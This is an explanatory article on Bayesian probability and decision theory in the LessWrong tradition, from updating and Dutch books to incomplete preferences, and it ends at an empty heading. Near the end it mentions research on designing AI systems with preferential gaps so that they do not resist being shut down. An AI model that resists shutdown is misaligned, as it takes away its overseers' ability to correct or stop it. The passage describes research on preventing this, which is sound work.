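# Bayesian probability in the LessWrong approach to prediction and decision

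## Degrees of belief, Bayes' theorem and the origins of the LessWrong approach

On the Bayesian view, a probability measures how strongly a reasoner believes a statement, given what that reasoner knows. LessWrong is a community blog, founded in 2009, whose writers use this view as their general standard for sound thinking. They apply it to forecasts, medical tests and more abstract questions, such as how an ideal agent should choose when others can predict its choice. In *What Do We Mean By “Rationality”?* (2009), Eliezer Yudkowsky, the artificial intelligence researcher who wrote the site's founding essays, distinguishes epistemic rationality, making one's beliefs more accurate, from instrumental rationality, achieving what one values. The rules for belief come from probability theory and those for action from decision theory.

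### Credences and Bayes' theorem

A credence is a degree of belief in a statement, given as a number from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). The statement has to be definite enough to be true or false, even if nobody can find out which. In *Probability Theory* (2003), the book that did most to shape Yudkowsky's outlook, E. T. Jaynes gives "Beethoven and Berlioz never met" as a statement that qualifies, even if historians never settle it, and "Beethoven's music has a better sustained quality than Berlioz's" as one that is not definite enough.

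To be consistent, a person's credences in a statement and its denial must add up to 1, and their credence that two statements are both true can't exceed their credence in either one. People easily break the second rule. Someone who thinks Bill is more likely to be an accountant who plays jazz than to play jazz is mistaken whatever Bill is like, because every accountant who plays jazz also plays jazz.

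The probability of A given B, written P(A|B), is the probability of both divided by the probability of B:

P(A|B) = P(A and B) / P(B)

In other words, the probability of A given B is the share of cases of B that are also cases of A. Swapping A and B can change this probability a great deal. Suppose 40% of the eggs in a barrel contain pearls, and 30% of the eggs with pearls and 10% of the empty ones are painted blue. The probability that an egg with a pearl is blue is 30%. But 12% of all the eggs are blue with a pearl and 6% are blue and empty, so the probability that a blue egg contains a pearl is 12/18, or about 67%.

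Bayes' theorem is the general rule for turning a conditional probability round. Let H be a hypothesis and E a piece of evidence. By the definition above, the probability of H and E together equals P(E|H) × P(H), and it also equals P(H|E) × P(E). Setting the two equal and dividing by P(E) gives

P(H|E) = P(E|H) × P(H) / P(E)

where P(E) adds up the two ways in which the evidence can come about, with H true and with H false:

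P(E) = P(E|H) × P(H) + P(E|not-H) × P(not-H)

P(H) is the prior, the credence before the evidence arrives, and P(H|E) is the posterior, the credence afterwards. No school of statistics disputes the theorem as algebra. Bayesians are the people who use it as a rule for changing their minds. When they learn E and nothing more, they replace their old credence in H with their old credence in H given E. This is called updating, or conditionalization.

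### The mammography case

Yudkowsky's standard illustration comes from *An Intuitive Explanation of Bayes's Theorem*, an abridged version of which is on the website Read the Sequences with his other early essays. One per cent of women aged forty who go for routine screening have breast cancer. A mammogram comes back positive for 80% of the women who have cancer and for 9.6% of those who do not. How likely is it that a woman in this group who gets a positive result has cancer?

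Most doctors say between 70% and 80%, and in the studies Yudkowsky cites only about 15% of them get it right. Counting heads is the easiest way to the correct answer. Out of 10,000 women, 100 have cancer, and 80 of those test positive. Of the 9,900 without cancer, about 950 test positive too. That makes 1,030 positive results, of which 80 come from women with cancer, and 80/1,030 is about 7.8%. The theorem gives the same figure:

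(0.8 × 0.01) / (0.8 × 0.01 + 0.096 × 0.99) = 0.008 / 0.10304 ≈ 0.078

The doctors report something close to the probability of a positive test given cancer, rather than the probability of cancer given a positive test, and they ignore the 1% prior. When researchers stated the problem in head counts instead of percentages, 46% of doctors solved it, which is a large improvement but still less than half. To see how much the prior matters, suppose that only one woman in a million had the disease. With the same detection rate, and false alarms for one healthy woman in ten, a woman who tested positive would still have less than a one in a hundred thousand chance of having cancer.

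Odds make the arithmetic lighter. A probability of 1% corresponds to odds of 1:99, one case for and ninety-nine against. Write Bayes' theorem once for H and once for not-H, divide the first equation by the second, and P(E) cancels:

P(H|E) / P(not-H|E) = [P(H) / P(not-H)] × [P(E|H) / P(E|not-H)]

The last factor is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. So posterior odds equal prior odds times the likelihood ratio. LessWrong's *Bayes' rule* proves this for any pair of rival hypotheses. For the mammogram, the likelihood ratio is 80 to 9.6, or 25:3. Multiplying 1:99 by 25:3 gives 25:297, and 25/(25 + 297) is again 7.8%.

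This form also shows how evidence accumulates. Yudkowsky invents a second test that detects 90% of cancers, gives a false alarm for 5% of healthy women, and errs independently of the mammogram. Its likelihood ratio is 18:1. If the same woman also tests positive on it, her odds go from 25:297 to 450:297, a probability of about 60%. The posterior from the first test serves as the prior for the second, and the result would be the same if the tests were taken in the opposite order.

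To decide what to do, a reasoner needs values as well as credences. The Bayesian rule is to choose the act with the highest expected utility, which is the average of the values of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the pain and worry of a biopsy have a value of −1, that a biopsy catches any cancer in time, and that leaving a cancer unfound has a value of −50. The biopsy then has an expected utility of −1. At a credence of 7.8% that the patient has cancer, doing nothing has an expected utility of 0.078 × −50, or −3.9, so the biopsy is the better choice. Before the mammogram, when the credence was 1%, doing nothing had an expected utility of −0.5 and was the better choice. The values stayed the same, but the credence rose past 2%, where the two acts have equal expected utility. Cold Takes' *The Bayesian Mindset*, an essay on making decisions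 in this way, points to a large academic literature of proofs in favour of this approach.

### Whose probability?

The 7.8% describes an observer's uncertainty about whether the woman has cancer. She either has it or does not, and a surgeon who had already seen the tumour would put the figure near 100%. Yudkowsky argues the general point in *Probability is in the Mind* with an example. Someone says that a coin is biased, but not in which direction or by how much, then tosses it and covers it with a hand. Yudkowsky asks whether the probability of heads is 0.5.

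Frequentists deny that the probability of heads is one half. They define probability as a long-run frequency, the share of heads in an endless series of tosses, and for a biased coin that share can be anything except one half. Bayesians accept one half because the coin has already landed, so the remaining uncertainty belongs to the person who has not looked, and nothing that person knows favours heads over tails.

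A credence of 0.5 in this case differs from a belief that the coin is fair, because the result of one toss changes the credence for the next. Suppose the owner thinks the coin is equally likely to be one that lands heads 80% of the time or one that lands tails 80% of the time. If the first toss comes up heads, the odds become 4:1 that the bias is towards heads, and the credence in heads on the second toss rises to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If the owner had known that the coin was fair, it would have stayed at 0.5. The Bayesian account therefore still includes long-run tendencies, as one of the things a person can be uncertain about.

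Yudkowsky then replaces the hand with a machine that tosses coins and gets heads half the time. A robot with sharp eyes and a good grasp of physics watches the machine and predicts each toss with 90% accuracy. When the robot assigns heads a probability of 0.9, a human bystander assigns it 0.5, and neither has made an error because they have different information. Yudkowsky says that neither number is the real probability, because there isn't one.

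An old puzzle illustrates the same point without physics. A mathematician with two children is asked whether at least one is a boy, and she says yes. This rules out only girl–girl from the four equally likely combinations, so the probability of two boys is 1/3. If she had instead been asked whether the eldest is a boy and said yes, the probability would be 1/2. In *My Bayesian Enlightenment* (2008), Yudkowsky recalls meeting a garbled version in which she volunteers that at least one of her children is a boy. A mother of one boy and one girl could just as easily have mentioned the girl, which halves the weight of the mixed families and brings the probability of two boys back to 1/2. The statement "at least one is a boy" therefore gives the listener different information depending on whether she was asked, even though the family is the same.

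Jaynes, a physicist at Washington University in St. Louis, used the name "mind projection fallacy" for the mistake of treating such numbers as properties of the objects themselves. *Probability Theory as Logic* (1990) describes two forms of it. People mistake something they have imagined for a real property of nature, or they take their own ignorance as a sign that nature is indeterminate. Talk of "random variables" and "stochastic processes" had bothered Jaynes since his student days because it made randomness sound like a property such as mass. He partly blamed English grammar, which makes it easy to slip between "there is noise in the room", a claim that something exists, and "the room is noisy", a report of how the room strikes the speaker.

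Jaynes also objected to frequentism on practical grounds. Suppose the standard formula gives a 46% probability of eight or more successes in a series of ten trials. If only three of the first six trials succeed, eight successes are no longer possible, and the 46% is useless to anyone who cares about that particular series. A frequentist can reply that the figure only described the long run of such series. Jaynes agreed, but said this was the problem, because scientists nearly always want to know about the case in front of them.

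The disagreement can affect the conclusions drawn from real data. Jaynes imagined two medical researchers who test the same treatment. One decides beforehand to stop at 100 patients. The other intends to go on until the data show a cure rate definitely above 60%. Both happen to stop at 100 patients with 70 cures. Standard frequentist methods treat these as different experiments because they could have ended differently, so one result may count as statistically significant while the other doesn't. Yudkowsky, who retells the story in *Beautiful Probability*, finds this absurd because the researcher's private intentions don't affect the probability of getting these results under any given hypothesis about the treatment. Frequentists reasonably answer that a researcher who may stop whenever the numbers look good will announce false discoveries more often, and that a method ought to guard against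 this. They want a guarantee about how often a procedure misleads, while Bayesians want a measure of what these data support.

Jaynes made the same charge against quantum physics, but his case there was weaker. According to the interpretation he attacked, some events have probabilities but no individual causes. He objected that failing to find a cause in an experiment doesn't prove there is none. But experiments on entangled particles, which test a theorem by the physicist John Bell, have since ruled out a wide class of hidden local causes, and many physicists accept that some outcomes would still be a matter of chance however much anyone knew. This doesn't undermine the Bayesian reading of coins and mammograms, where the uncertainty plainly comes from missing information.

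Yudkowsky calls probability "subjectively objective", meaning that probabilities are in the mind but people cannot set them as they please. Someone who buys one of a hundred million lottery tickets can decide to feel 90% sure of winning, but that won't make the ticket any more likely to win. Working out the chance means thinking about the tickets and balls, not the buyer's hopes. Yudkowsky admits that a mind with a strange enough prior could reason without error and still arrive at 90%, and that nobody can judge between priors without already having one. He still denies that this puts such a mind on an equal footing with his own, and he would expect it to lose. His account describes well how probability looks to the person reasoning, but it would not persuade someone with the strange prior, and it leaves open which priors are reasonable. Jaynes was stricter. He required reasoners with the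 same information to assign the same probabilities, which is why *Probability Theory*, a review of his book in Physics Today, puts him in an "objective degree-of-belief" school.

### From Laplace to LessWrong

The theorem is named after Thomas Bayes, an English minister whose essay on a special case of it was published in 1763, after his death. The French mathematician and astronomer Pierre-Simon Laplace found the general form and applied it to scientific data. Laplace saw probability as a way of dealing with partial ignorance in a world governed by strict laws. Nineteenth-century critics, including John Venn and George Boole, objected to how freely he assigned priors. In the twentieth century, Ronald Fisher and Jerzy Neyman developed the frequentist methods that most scientists came to learn.

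Degrees of belief returned to probability theory when Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher, proposed in 1926 to measure a person's belief by the bets that person would accept. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti made the same proposal a few years later. Both argued that anyone whose credences break the rules of probability is open to a set of bets that is certain to lose. De Finetti required little beyond this consistency, so two people could look at the same evidence and disagree. In the preface to his book, Jaynes writes that he long thought himself close to de Finetti but ended up with "little more than a loose philosophical agreement".

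Jaynes's slogan was "probability theory as extended logic". He opens the book with a policeman who hears a burglar alarm at night and sees a masked man climb out of a jeweller's broken window with a bag of jewellery. The policeman immediately concludes that the man is a thief. His conclusion is reasonable but not deductively certain, since the man might be the owner, who was on his way home from a masquerade and is rescuing his stock after a passing lorry threw a stone through the glass. Jaynes wanted to find the rules of such reasoning. He imagined a robot that would represent plausibility by numbers, agree roughly with common sense, use all its evidence and never reach two answers to one question by different routes. Drawing on a theorem that the physicist Richard Cox published in 1946, he argued that the robot would have to follow the ordinary rules of probability. Deductive logic is then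 the special case in which every credence is 0 or 1. Jaynes began lecturing on these ideas in 1956 and died in 1998 with the book unfinished. His colleague Larry Bretthorst edited it for publication in 2003.

Yudkowsky had thought of himself as a Bayesian since the argument over the mathematician's children, but before reading Jaynes he regarded Bayes' rule as one handy tool among many. From Jaynes, he writes, he took the idea that probability theory was "The Rules", and that anyone who departs from them loses accuracy, even when the departure is unavoidable. In November 2006 he and the economist Robin Hanson became the main writers of Overcoming Bias, a group blog about human error and how to reduce it, where Yudkowsky posted almost daily. According to LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong*, his posts were used to start a new site, LessWrong, in February 2009, and Overcoming Bias became Hanson's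 own blog. The essays were first known as the Sequences and later appeared as an edited volume, *Rationality: A-Z*.

Yudkowsky and his readers took existing mathematics and used it as a standard for a wider range of things. *Beautiful Probability* compares the exact Bayesian calculation to the Carnot engine, the ideal heat engine of thermodynamics. Nobody can put a Carnot engine in a car, but it sets a limit that every real engine falls short of, and knowing that limit helps engineers. Yudkowsky argues that people must likewise usually settle for approximations, which work to the extent that they come near the Bayesian answer. His example is linear regression, the ordinary method of fitting a straight line to data, which picks the most probable line given a flat prior and bell-shaped errors.

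The analogy with Carnot's engine is a strong claim. Physicists can prove that no engine working between the same two temperatures is more efficient than Carnot's. The Bayesian calculation is unbeatable only relative to its prior and list of hypotheses, so the ideal reasoner can do badly if those are poor. Yudkowsky's claim has met resistance on LessWrong, where *Contra Yudkowsky's Ideal Bayesian* argues that the ideal fails even on simple mathematical problems, and that a Bayesian Einstein would have had to spread credence over every possible law of physics before starting work.

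In daily life the ideal mostly helps people organize their thinking. LessWrong's guide to Bayes' rule describes a woman whose date, a 96% match on a dating site, cancelled without giving a reason. Unsure whether this was a bad sign, she wrote down her guesses of how common undesirable dates were among such matches and how often desirable and undesirable dates would cancel like that. She then multiplied and got a probability of about 88% that he was not worth pursuing. According to the guide, this showed her what her own guesses already implied. The same page quotes the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who found that unusually good forecasters often know the theorem but seldom calculate with it, though they do revise their opinions often and in proportion to the evidence.

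The other use was the design of agents, which had been Yudkowsky's motive from the start. He wanted to know how to build an artificial intelligence with safe goals, and had come to distrust any plan, including his own, that was supported mainly by seeming like a good idea. Jaynes had shown him what it was like to know that only one way of doing something was right, and why. He took up probability and decision theory to extend them to agents that reason about themselves and rewrite their own workings. This soon led him to cases the theory was not designed for, and by 2009 he was naming two of them in *What Do We Mean By “Rationality”?*. Problems in which the number of observers is uncertain call the rules of probability into question, and problems in which someone else may predict an agent's decision before the agent makes it call the rules of choice into question.

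## Why degrees of belief should obey the rules of probability

The rules of probability come down to three axioms, which the Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov set out in 1933. Applied to credences, or degrees of belief, the axioms are as follows. No credence is below 0. A statement that is certain on logical grounds has a credence of 1. If two statements cannot both be true, the credence that one or the other is true equals the sum of the credences in each. Philosophers call the view that rational credences obey these axioms probabilism. Few of them reject it, but they disagree about what supports it. Writers on LessWrong have also used the arguments for probabilism to reach a much stronger conclusion, that any agent which doesn't waste the things it wants must behave as if it were maximizing expected utility.

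### The Dutch book argument

Suppose a woman has a credence of 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and a credence of 0.6 that it won't. By her credences, a ticket that pays $1 if it rains is worth 60 cents, and so is a ticket that pays $1 if it doesn't. A bookmaker sells her both for $1.20. Exactly one will pay out, so she loses 20 cents whether or not it rains. If both her credences had been 0.4, the bookmaker would have bought the two tickets from her for 80 cents and collected $1.

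A Dutch book is a set of bets that loses money in every possible case. Suppose an agent has a price for each statement at which it is willing either to buy or to sell a ticket that pays $1 if the statement is true. According to the Dutch book theorem, if those prices violate the axioms of probability, then some set of bets at those prices guarantees the agent a loss. Ramsey mentioned this danger in passing, and de Finetti published the first proof that it applies to any violation of the axioms.

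For each axiom, the proof shows how to construct bets that guarantee a loss for an agent who violates it. An agent whose credence in a statement is above 1, for example, will pay more than $1 for a ticket that pays out at most $1. For the addition rule, the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* uses an agent who has credences of 0.4 and 0.2 in two mutually exclusive statements, but a credence of only 0.5 that one or the other is true. The agent will pay 60 cents in total for a $1 ticket on each statement, and will sell a $1 ticket on "one or the other" for 50 cents. The agent loses 10 cents whatever happens, because any payout from the separate tickets is owed to the buyer of the combined one.

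In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), Yudkowsky extends the method to conditional probability. Suppose someone values a ticket that pays $1 if it rains at 60 cents, and a ticket that pays $1 if there is both rain and wind at 20 cents. They value a third ticket at 70 cents. It pays $1 if there is both rain and wind, and its price is refunded if there is no rain. An opponent sells them the first and third tickets and buys the second. If it stays dry, the opponent refunds the 70 cents and gains 40 cents, the price of the rain ticket minus the 20 cents paid for the joint one. If it rains, the opponent has collected $1.30, spent 20 cents on the joint ticket and paid out $1 on the rain ticket, for a gain of 10 cents. Wind makes no difference, because the payouts on the other two tickets cancel. Given the other two prices, the only safe price for the joint ticket is 0.6 × 0.7,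 or 42 cents, as the definition of conditional probability requires. This argument shows how credences must fit together at one time. Whether the person should raise their credence in wind to 0.7 once it rains requires a further argument, with bets placed at different times.

John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved the converse of the Dutch book theorem in 1955, which says that if an agent's prices obey the axioms, no finite set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss. Every bet at such prices has an expected payoff of zero, so a bundle of them does too, because its expected payoff is the sum of the expected payoffs of its parts. That average could not be zero if every possible result were a loss. Without the converse, the Dutch book theorem would give little reason to obey the axioms, because an agent who obeyed them might still face a guaranteed loss.

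### From prices to beliefs

Both theorems concern prices, so to reach a conclusion about belief, the argument also needs the premise that someone with a credence of 0.6 in rain regards 60 cents as a fair price for the ticket and will take either side of the bet. De Finetti made this true by defining credences as betting prices, but it is false of real people. The best-known counterexample is the St Petersburg gamble. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands tails and pays £2 if that happens on the first toss, £4 on the second, £8 on the third and so on. Each possible length of the game adds £1 to the expected payoff, so the total is infinite, yet hardly anyone would give up all they own to play. Daniel Bernoulli explained this in the eighteenth century by observing that an extra pound means less to the rich than to the poor. If utility is the logarithm of wealth, as he proposed, a person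 with £1,000 should pay no more than £10.95.

Buying a bet can also change the belief it was supposed to measure. A man who is nearly certain that he won't buy any bets today should not pay 95 pence for a ticket that pays £1 if he buys none, because buying the ticket ensures that he loses.

Losing money is also not the same as being irrational. An agent with incoherent credences may never meet a clever bookmaker, or may refuse to bet. The bookmaker could even take the other side of every bet and give the agent a sure profit. The philosopher Alan Hájek calls this a "Czech book" and points out that it seems to support breaking the axioms just as well as the Dutch book supports obeying them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* reports Hájek's solution, which is to assume that agents accept favourable bets as well as fair ones. Coherent agents would then also accept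 bets that guarantee a profit, so only the sure loss is unique to incoherent agents.

*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* repairs the argument without relying on real bookmakers. It supposes that the woman has a double with the same credences, who wants only money, values every extra dollar equally and always maximizes expected utility. The double would accept the Dutch book, at least when the bets are on something they cannot influence, such as the weather. Accepting a certain and avoidable loss is irrational for someone who wants only money. The double's desires are odd but consistent, and she acts on them correctly, so the fault must lie in her credences. Whether beliefs are rational does not depend on what the believer wants, so the woman's credences are irrational too.

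The weakest step is probably the claim that the double acts in the right way, because it takes expected utility for granted. A doubter could also say that she should look at both tickets together, see that they are worth exactly $1 between them, and refuse to pay more. But then she is valuing the same dollar at $1.20 as two tickets and at $1 as a banknote. Ramsey and de Finetti regarded incoherence as a kind of inconsistency, and this is the most convincing version of their argument. The 20-cent loss is evidence of the inconsistency, whether or not anyone collects the money. The argument is least convincing for mathematical claims that a person hasn't yet worked out, because any doubt about a true one counts as incoherent.

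### Cox's theorem

Cox's theorem, which Jaynes used to derive the rules for his reasoning robot, involves no bets and no desires. Cox started from the following assumptions about plausibility:

- The plausibility of a statement, given some information, is a single real number, and equivalent statements on the same information have the same plausibility.
- The plausibility of not-A depends only on the plausibility of A.
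- The plausibility of "A and B" depends only on the plausibility of B and the plausibility of A given B.
- The functions that express these dependences are smooth, and a rise in the plausibility of either part makes "A and B" more plausible.

Call the function for "and" F. A reasoner can work out the plausibility of "A and B and C" by joining A and B first or by joining B and C first, and must get the same answer both ways. So F has to satisfy

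F(F(x, y), z) = F(x, F(y, z))

Multiplication has this property, and Cox showed that any smooth, increasing function with it is multiplication on a different scale. After a suitable change of scale, the plausibility of "A and B" is the plausibility of A times the plausibility of B given A. Similar reasoning about "not" gives a scale on which the plausibilities of A and not-A add up to 1. Cox concluded that anyone who meets the assumptions is using probabilities, perhaps on an unfamiliar scale.

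Cox's theorem does not rule out the woman's 0.6 for rain and 0.6 for no rain, because 0.6 might be the number for "as likely as not" on her scale. It rules them out only if she mixes scales, as she does when she pays 60 cents for each ticket. The Dutch book argument adds a connection between the numbers and what a person does with them, which Cox's theorem lacks.

In 1999 the computer scientist Joseph Halpern showed that Cox's conditions are not enough to prove the theorem. He described a world with only twelve possible states and a way of assigning plausibilities in it that meets the conditions but cannot be rescaled into a probability. The equation for F has to hold only for combinations of plausibilities that arise in that world. Twelve states produce finitely many combinations, and between them F can differ from multiplication without violating the equation. The theorem therefore needs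 the further assumption that plausibilities lie arbitrarily close together, which requires infinitely many statements.

Defenders of Cox answer that rules of reasoning should not depend on how many statements are under discussion. A reasoner can always be asked about another coin toss, and enough tosses fill in the spaces between degrees of belief. That seems a fair reply for Jaynes, who wanted one set of rules for every subject. But it means the theorem is about rules that must work for any subject, so it does not show that a particular set of opinions about twelve states is inconsistent. Someone who thinks that evidence sometimes supports only a rough range will reject the first assumption anyway.

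### Preferences that reveal probabilities

Instead of beliefs, one can start from choices. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern considered an agent that compares lotteries, meaning outcomes with stated probabilities. They used four axioms:

- **Completeness.** For any two lotteries, the agent prefers one to the other or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity.** If the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
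- **Independence.** If the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a 30% chance of X and otherwise Z to a 30% chance of Y and otherwise Z. The same holds for any other positive chance and any Z.
- **Continuity.** If the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some mixture of X and Z is better than Y and some other mixture of them is worse.

An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms exactly when there is a utility function such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The function is unique except for the choice of zero point and unit, as with temperature scales.

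This theorem gives no reason to have probabilistic credences, because it assumes that the probabilities in each lottery are already given. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage dropped that assumption. His agent chooses between acts, and an act is a list of what would happen in each possible state of the world. If the agent would rather receive a prize if it rains tomorrow than the same prize if the home team wins, it considers rain more likely than a win. Such comparisons can be turned into numbers by using a draw from a hundred tickets that the agent considers equally likely to be drawn. An agent that would rather bet on rain than on any 59 tickets, but would rather bet on any 61 tickets than on rain, has a credence in rain of about 0.6.

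De Finetti had already tried to derive credences from comparisons. His main condition was that if you find it more likely that Bob is German than that he is French, you must also find "German or Russian" more likely than "French or Russian". He conjectured that this, with a few simpler conditions, would always yield a probability function, but it doesn't for some small sets of statements. Savage's axioms avoid the problem by requiring that the agent can divide the world into as many small pieces as necessary to measure its credences. These pieces serve the same purpose as the tickets. Savage showed that if an agent's preferences satisfy his axioms, there is exactly one probability function which, together with a utility function, makes the agent always prefer the act with the higher expected utility.

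Savage's agent acts as if it had those credences. The philosopher Lyle Zynda later pointed out that the same preferences fit other descriptions, in which the credences break the probability axioms and the agent follows a rule other than maximizing expected utility. So the theorem supports probabilism only for someone who already thinks expected utility is the right way to connect belief with action. The theorem's own axioms also go well beyond logic, since they require preferences about every possible act, which no ordinary person has.

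### Wald's theorem and Yudkowsky's essay

The statistician Abraham Wald's complete class theorem, unlike the two representation theorems, is about waste or loss. A policy is dominated if some other policy does at least as well in every state of the world and better in at least one. Suppose, with invented values, that carrying an umbrella is worth 5 whatever the weather, going without one is worth 0 in rain and 10 when it is dry, and wearing a thin raincoat is worth 2 in rain and 6 when it is dry. Tossing a coin to decide between the umbrella and nothing is worth 2.5 on average in rain and 7.5 when it is dry, so it dominates the raincoat. The raincoat is also not the best choice at any credence in rain, because it beats the umbrella only when the credence is below 25% and beats going without only when it is above 67%. A better raincoat, worth 3 in rain and 8 when it is dry, is undominated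 and is the best choice when the credence in rain is between 40% and 60%.

Wald's theorem generalizes this match. If there are finitely many states and options, and the agent can toss coins to choose among the options, a policy is undominated exactly when it maximizes expected utility for some assignment of probabilities that gives every state a positive chance. A policy can include a response to each possible observation, so an undominated agent behaves as if it had a prior and updated it. The theorem places almost no restrictions on the prior, and it applies only to agents that already have a definite value for every outcome and judge coin tosses by their average value.

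Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* tries to explain why so many results of this sort reach similar conclusions. It begins with a man who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. He pays a penny to exchange a slice of mushroom for pineapple. He then swaps the pineapple for onion and the onion for mushroom, which leaves him with the slice he started with and a penny less. This is a money pump, the equivalent of a Dutch book for preferences rather than beliefs.

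A hospital administrator with a fixed budget who spends $1 million to save one life, but turns down a $100,000 dialysis machine that would save three, could save more people by moving the money. To save as many lives as possible, he must act as if every life had about the same price, even if he would be horrified to name one. In Yudkowsky's example about uncertainty, a person who gives heads a probability of 60% and tails 70% will trade a whole apple for 0.8 apples if a coin lands heads and 0.8 apples if it lands tails, because they value the two bets together at 0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04 apples.

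His most elaborate case is an adapted form of the Allais paradox, a choice experiment named after the French economist Maurice Allais. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. No utility function is consistent with both preferences. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, the first preference implies that $1 million has more than 0.9 times the utility of $5 million, and the second implies that it has less. The second pair of gambles is equivalent to a coin toss for the right to play the first pair, so the preferences violate the independence axiom.

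To show how these preferences can lose money, Yudkowsky imagines a switch set to A and a coin about to be tossed. If the coin lands heads, the player gets nothing, and if it lands tails, the player gets 1A or 1B, depending on the switch. Before the toss, this is a choice between 2A and 2B, so the player pays a penny to move the switch to B. After the coin lands tails, the choice is between 1A and 1B, so the player pays another penny to move the switch back to A.

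Yudkowsky concedes in a footnote that none of these demonstrations is a proof. He relies on Wald's theorem for the claim that agents must weight outcomes by something like probabilities, and says he cannot reduce that theorem to a simple demonstration. He argues that many different theorems show a penalty for departing from expected utility, and that no rival theory has a comparable collection behind it. He therefore recommends expected utility as the "interim answer" to how a person should check their decisions and how a very capable machine would look from outside.

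### Thornley's objection

In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley objected that no theorem in the collection proves what Yudkowsky and many other writers had concluded from it: that an agent is liable to choose dominated strategies unless it can be described as maximizing expected utility. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage don't involve domination. Cox's theorem doesn't involve preferences, and Dutch book arguments restrict credences but not preferences. Wald's theorem does concern domination, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are already complete and transitive.

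Completeness requires more than choosing something when offered two options, since an agent can choose without having a preference. An agent can lack a preference in two ways. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of $10 will take either, and adding a dollar to one pot will make them prefer it. The same person may be unable to rank a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album, even if a dollar is added to the egg. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. An agent with such gaps does not maximize expected utility, because no single scale of utility can represent them.

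A money pump can exploit these gaps. Let A be the egg, A-minus the egg less a dollar, and B the album. The agent prefers A to A-minus but has no preference between B and either of them. It starts with A and may swap it for B. If it does, it may then swap B for A-minus. Its preferences allow both swaps, but an agent that makes both ends up with A-minus when it could have kept A.

Its preferences don't require the swaps either, unlike those in the pizza cycle. Thornley proposes that the agent never choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. The agent can still swap A for B, but then it keeps B. Following this policy never means acting against a preference, provided that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows which trades are coming and that it can predict its own later choices. Such an agent would avoid going past any point where every later option was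 worse than what it held. An agent that doesn't know which trades are coming may still lose out, but this is due to its ignorance, and a maximizer of expected utility can lose just as much for the same reason.

A drawback of this policy is that two agents with the same preferences, the same possession and the same offer can act differently because of their pasts. An agent that gave up A for B must refuse A-minus, while an agent that started with B may accept it. Anyone who believes that a rational choice depends only on what can still happen has a reason to object, though that reason doesn't come from any of the theorems.

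### Replies to Thornley

Some readers replied that the mistake was one of wording. Any summary of a theorem in ordinary English leaves out some conditions, they said, and the conclusion follows from Wald's theorem once completeness and transitivity are put back. It does follow, but those two conditions are half of what the conclusion was supposed to establish. A money pump like the pizza cycle supports only part of them. It rules out cycles of strict preference, which is weaker than full transitivity, and the known money pumps for the rest of transitivity assume completeness.

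John Wentworth and David Lorell made a more substantial reply in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023). Wentworth had argued four years earlier that incomplete preferences were harmless, but he changed his mind. They imagine sharing a pizza, where each can veto any trade. John prefers pepperoni to mushroom and mushroom to anchovy. David prefers anchovy to pepperoni and pepperoni to mushroom. Together they prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but have no preference between anchovy and either of the others. If they have mushroom, John vetoes a trade for anchovy. If they have anchovy, David vetoes a trade for pepperoni. So they can get stuck with mushroom even when they could trade it for anchovy and then trade the anchovy for pepperoni, which they both prefer to mushroom.

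Their remedy is a contract under which John gives up his veto on moving from mushroom to anchovy with some probability, and David gives up his veto on moving from anchovy to pepperoni with some probability. If they choose the probabilities well, they end up with anchovy as often as before, mushroom less often and pepperoni more often. Both gain, and repeated contracts of this kind complete the pair's preferences. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that agents with serious gaps in their preferences have an incentive to close them. They present this argument as an intuitive sketch, and it requires John and David to agree on how likely the various offers are.

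Thornley replied that the pair do badly because they look only one trade ahead. An agent that knew it could trade for anchovy and then for pepperoni could make both trades without a contract and keep its preference gaps in other situations. An agent that can't see ahead doesn't know what it missed, so it has no reason to change itself. The contract argument still applies where a designer with foresight builds an agent without it, or where evolution or training has the same effect as such a designer. The argument therefore gives a reason to expect complete preferences in some agents, but it does not show that an agent needs them to avoid dominated strategies.

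Sami Petersen supplied the missing mathematics in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023). Petersen's agent considers the complete plans available to it, discards any that are worse than another plan, and picks freely among the rest. At later choices, it also avoids any plan that was worse than an alternative at an earlier stage. Petersen proved that such an agent avoids dominated plans even if its preferences are incomplete, both with and without uncertainty. This settles the narrow question in Thornley's favour.

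After enough choices, the agent may still act exactly like one with complete preferences. This matters to Thornley, who hopes to use preferential gaps to design AI systems that do not resist being shut down. Petersen compares the agent to a mule that cannot rank hay against water and walks towards one of them at random. Once it is walking, its destination is predictable, but it did not prefer that destination when it set out. A reader commenting on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objected that this only moves the narrowing of the agent's options to the start. Petersen's description and the reader's both fit the mule. A single walk looks the same whether or not the mule had a preference, but over many walks a mule without one will sometimes go the other way.

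Incomplete preferences have also been studied outside LessWrong. Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, argues that rational preferences need not be complete, and need not be transitive as long as no cycle of them contains a strict preference. Nau (2006), in *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, develops a version of expected utility theory without completeness. The agent has a set of expected-utility rankings instead of one, and prefers an option only when all of them agree. This keeps much of the Bayesian method, but the agent no longer has a single credence for each statement.

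### The independence axiom

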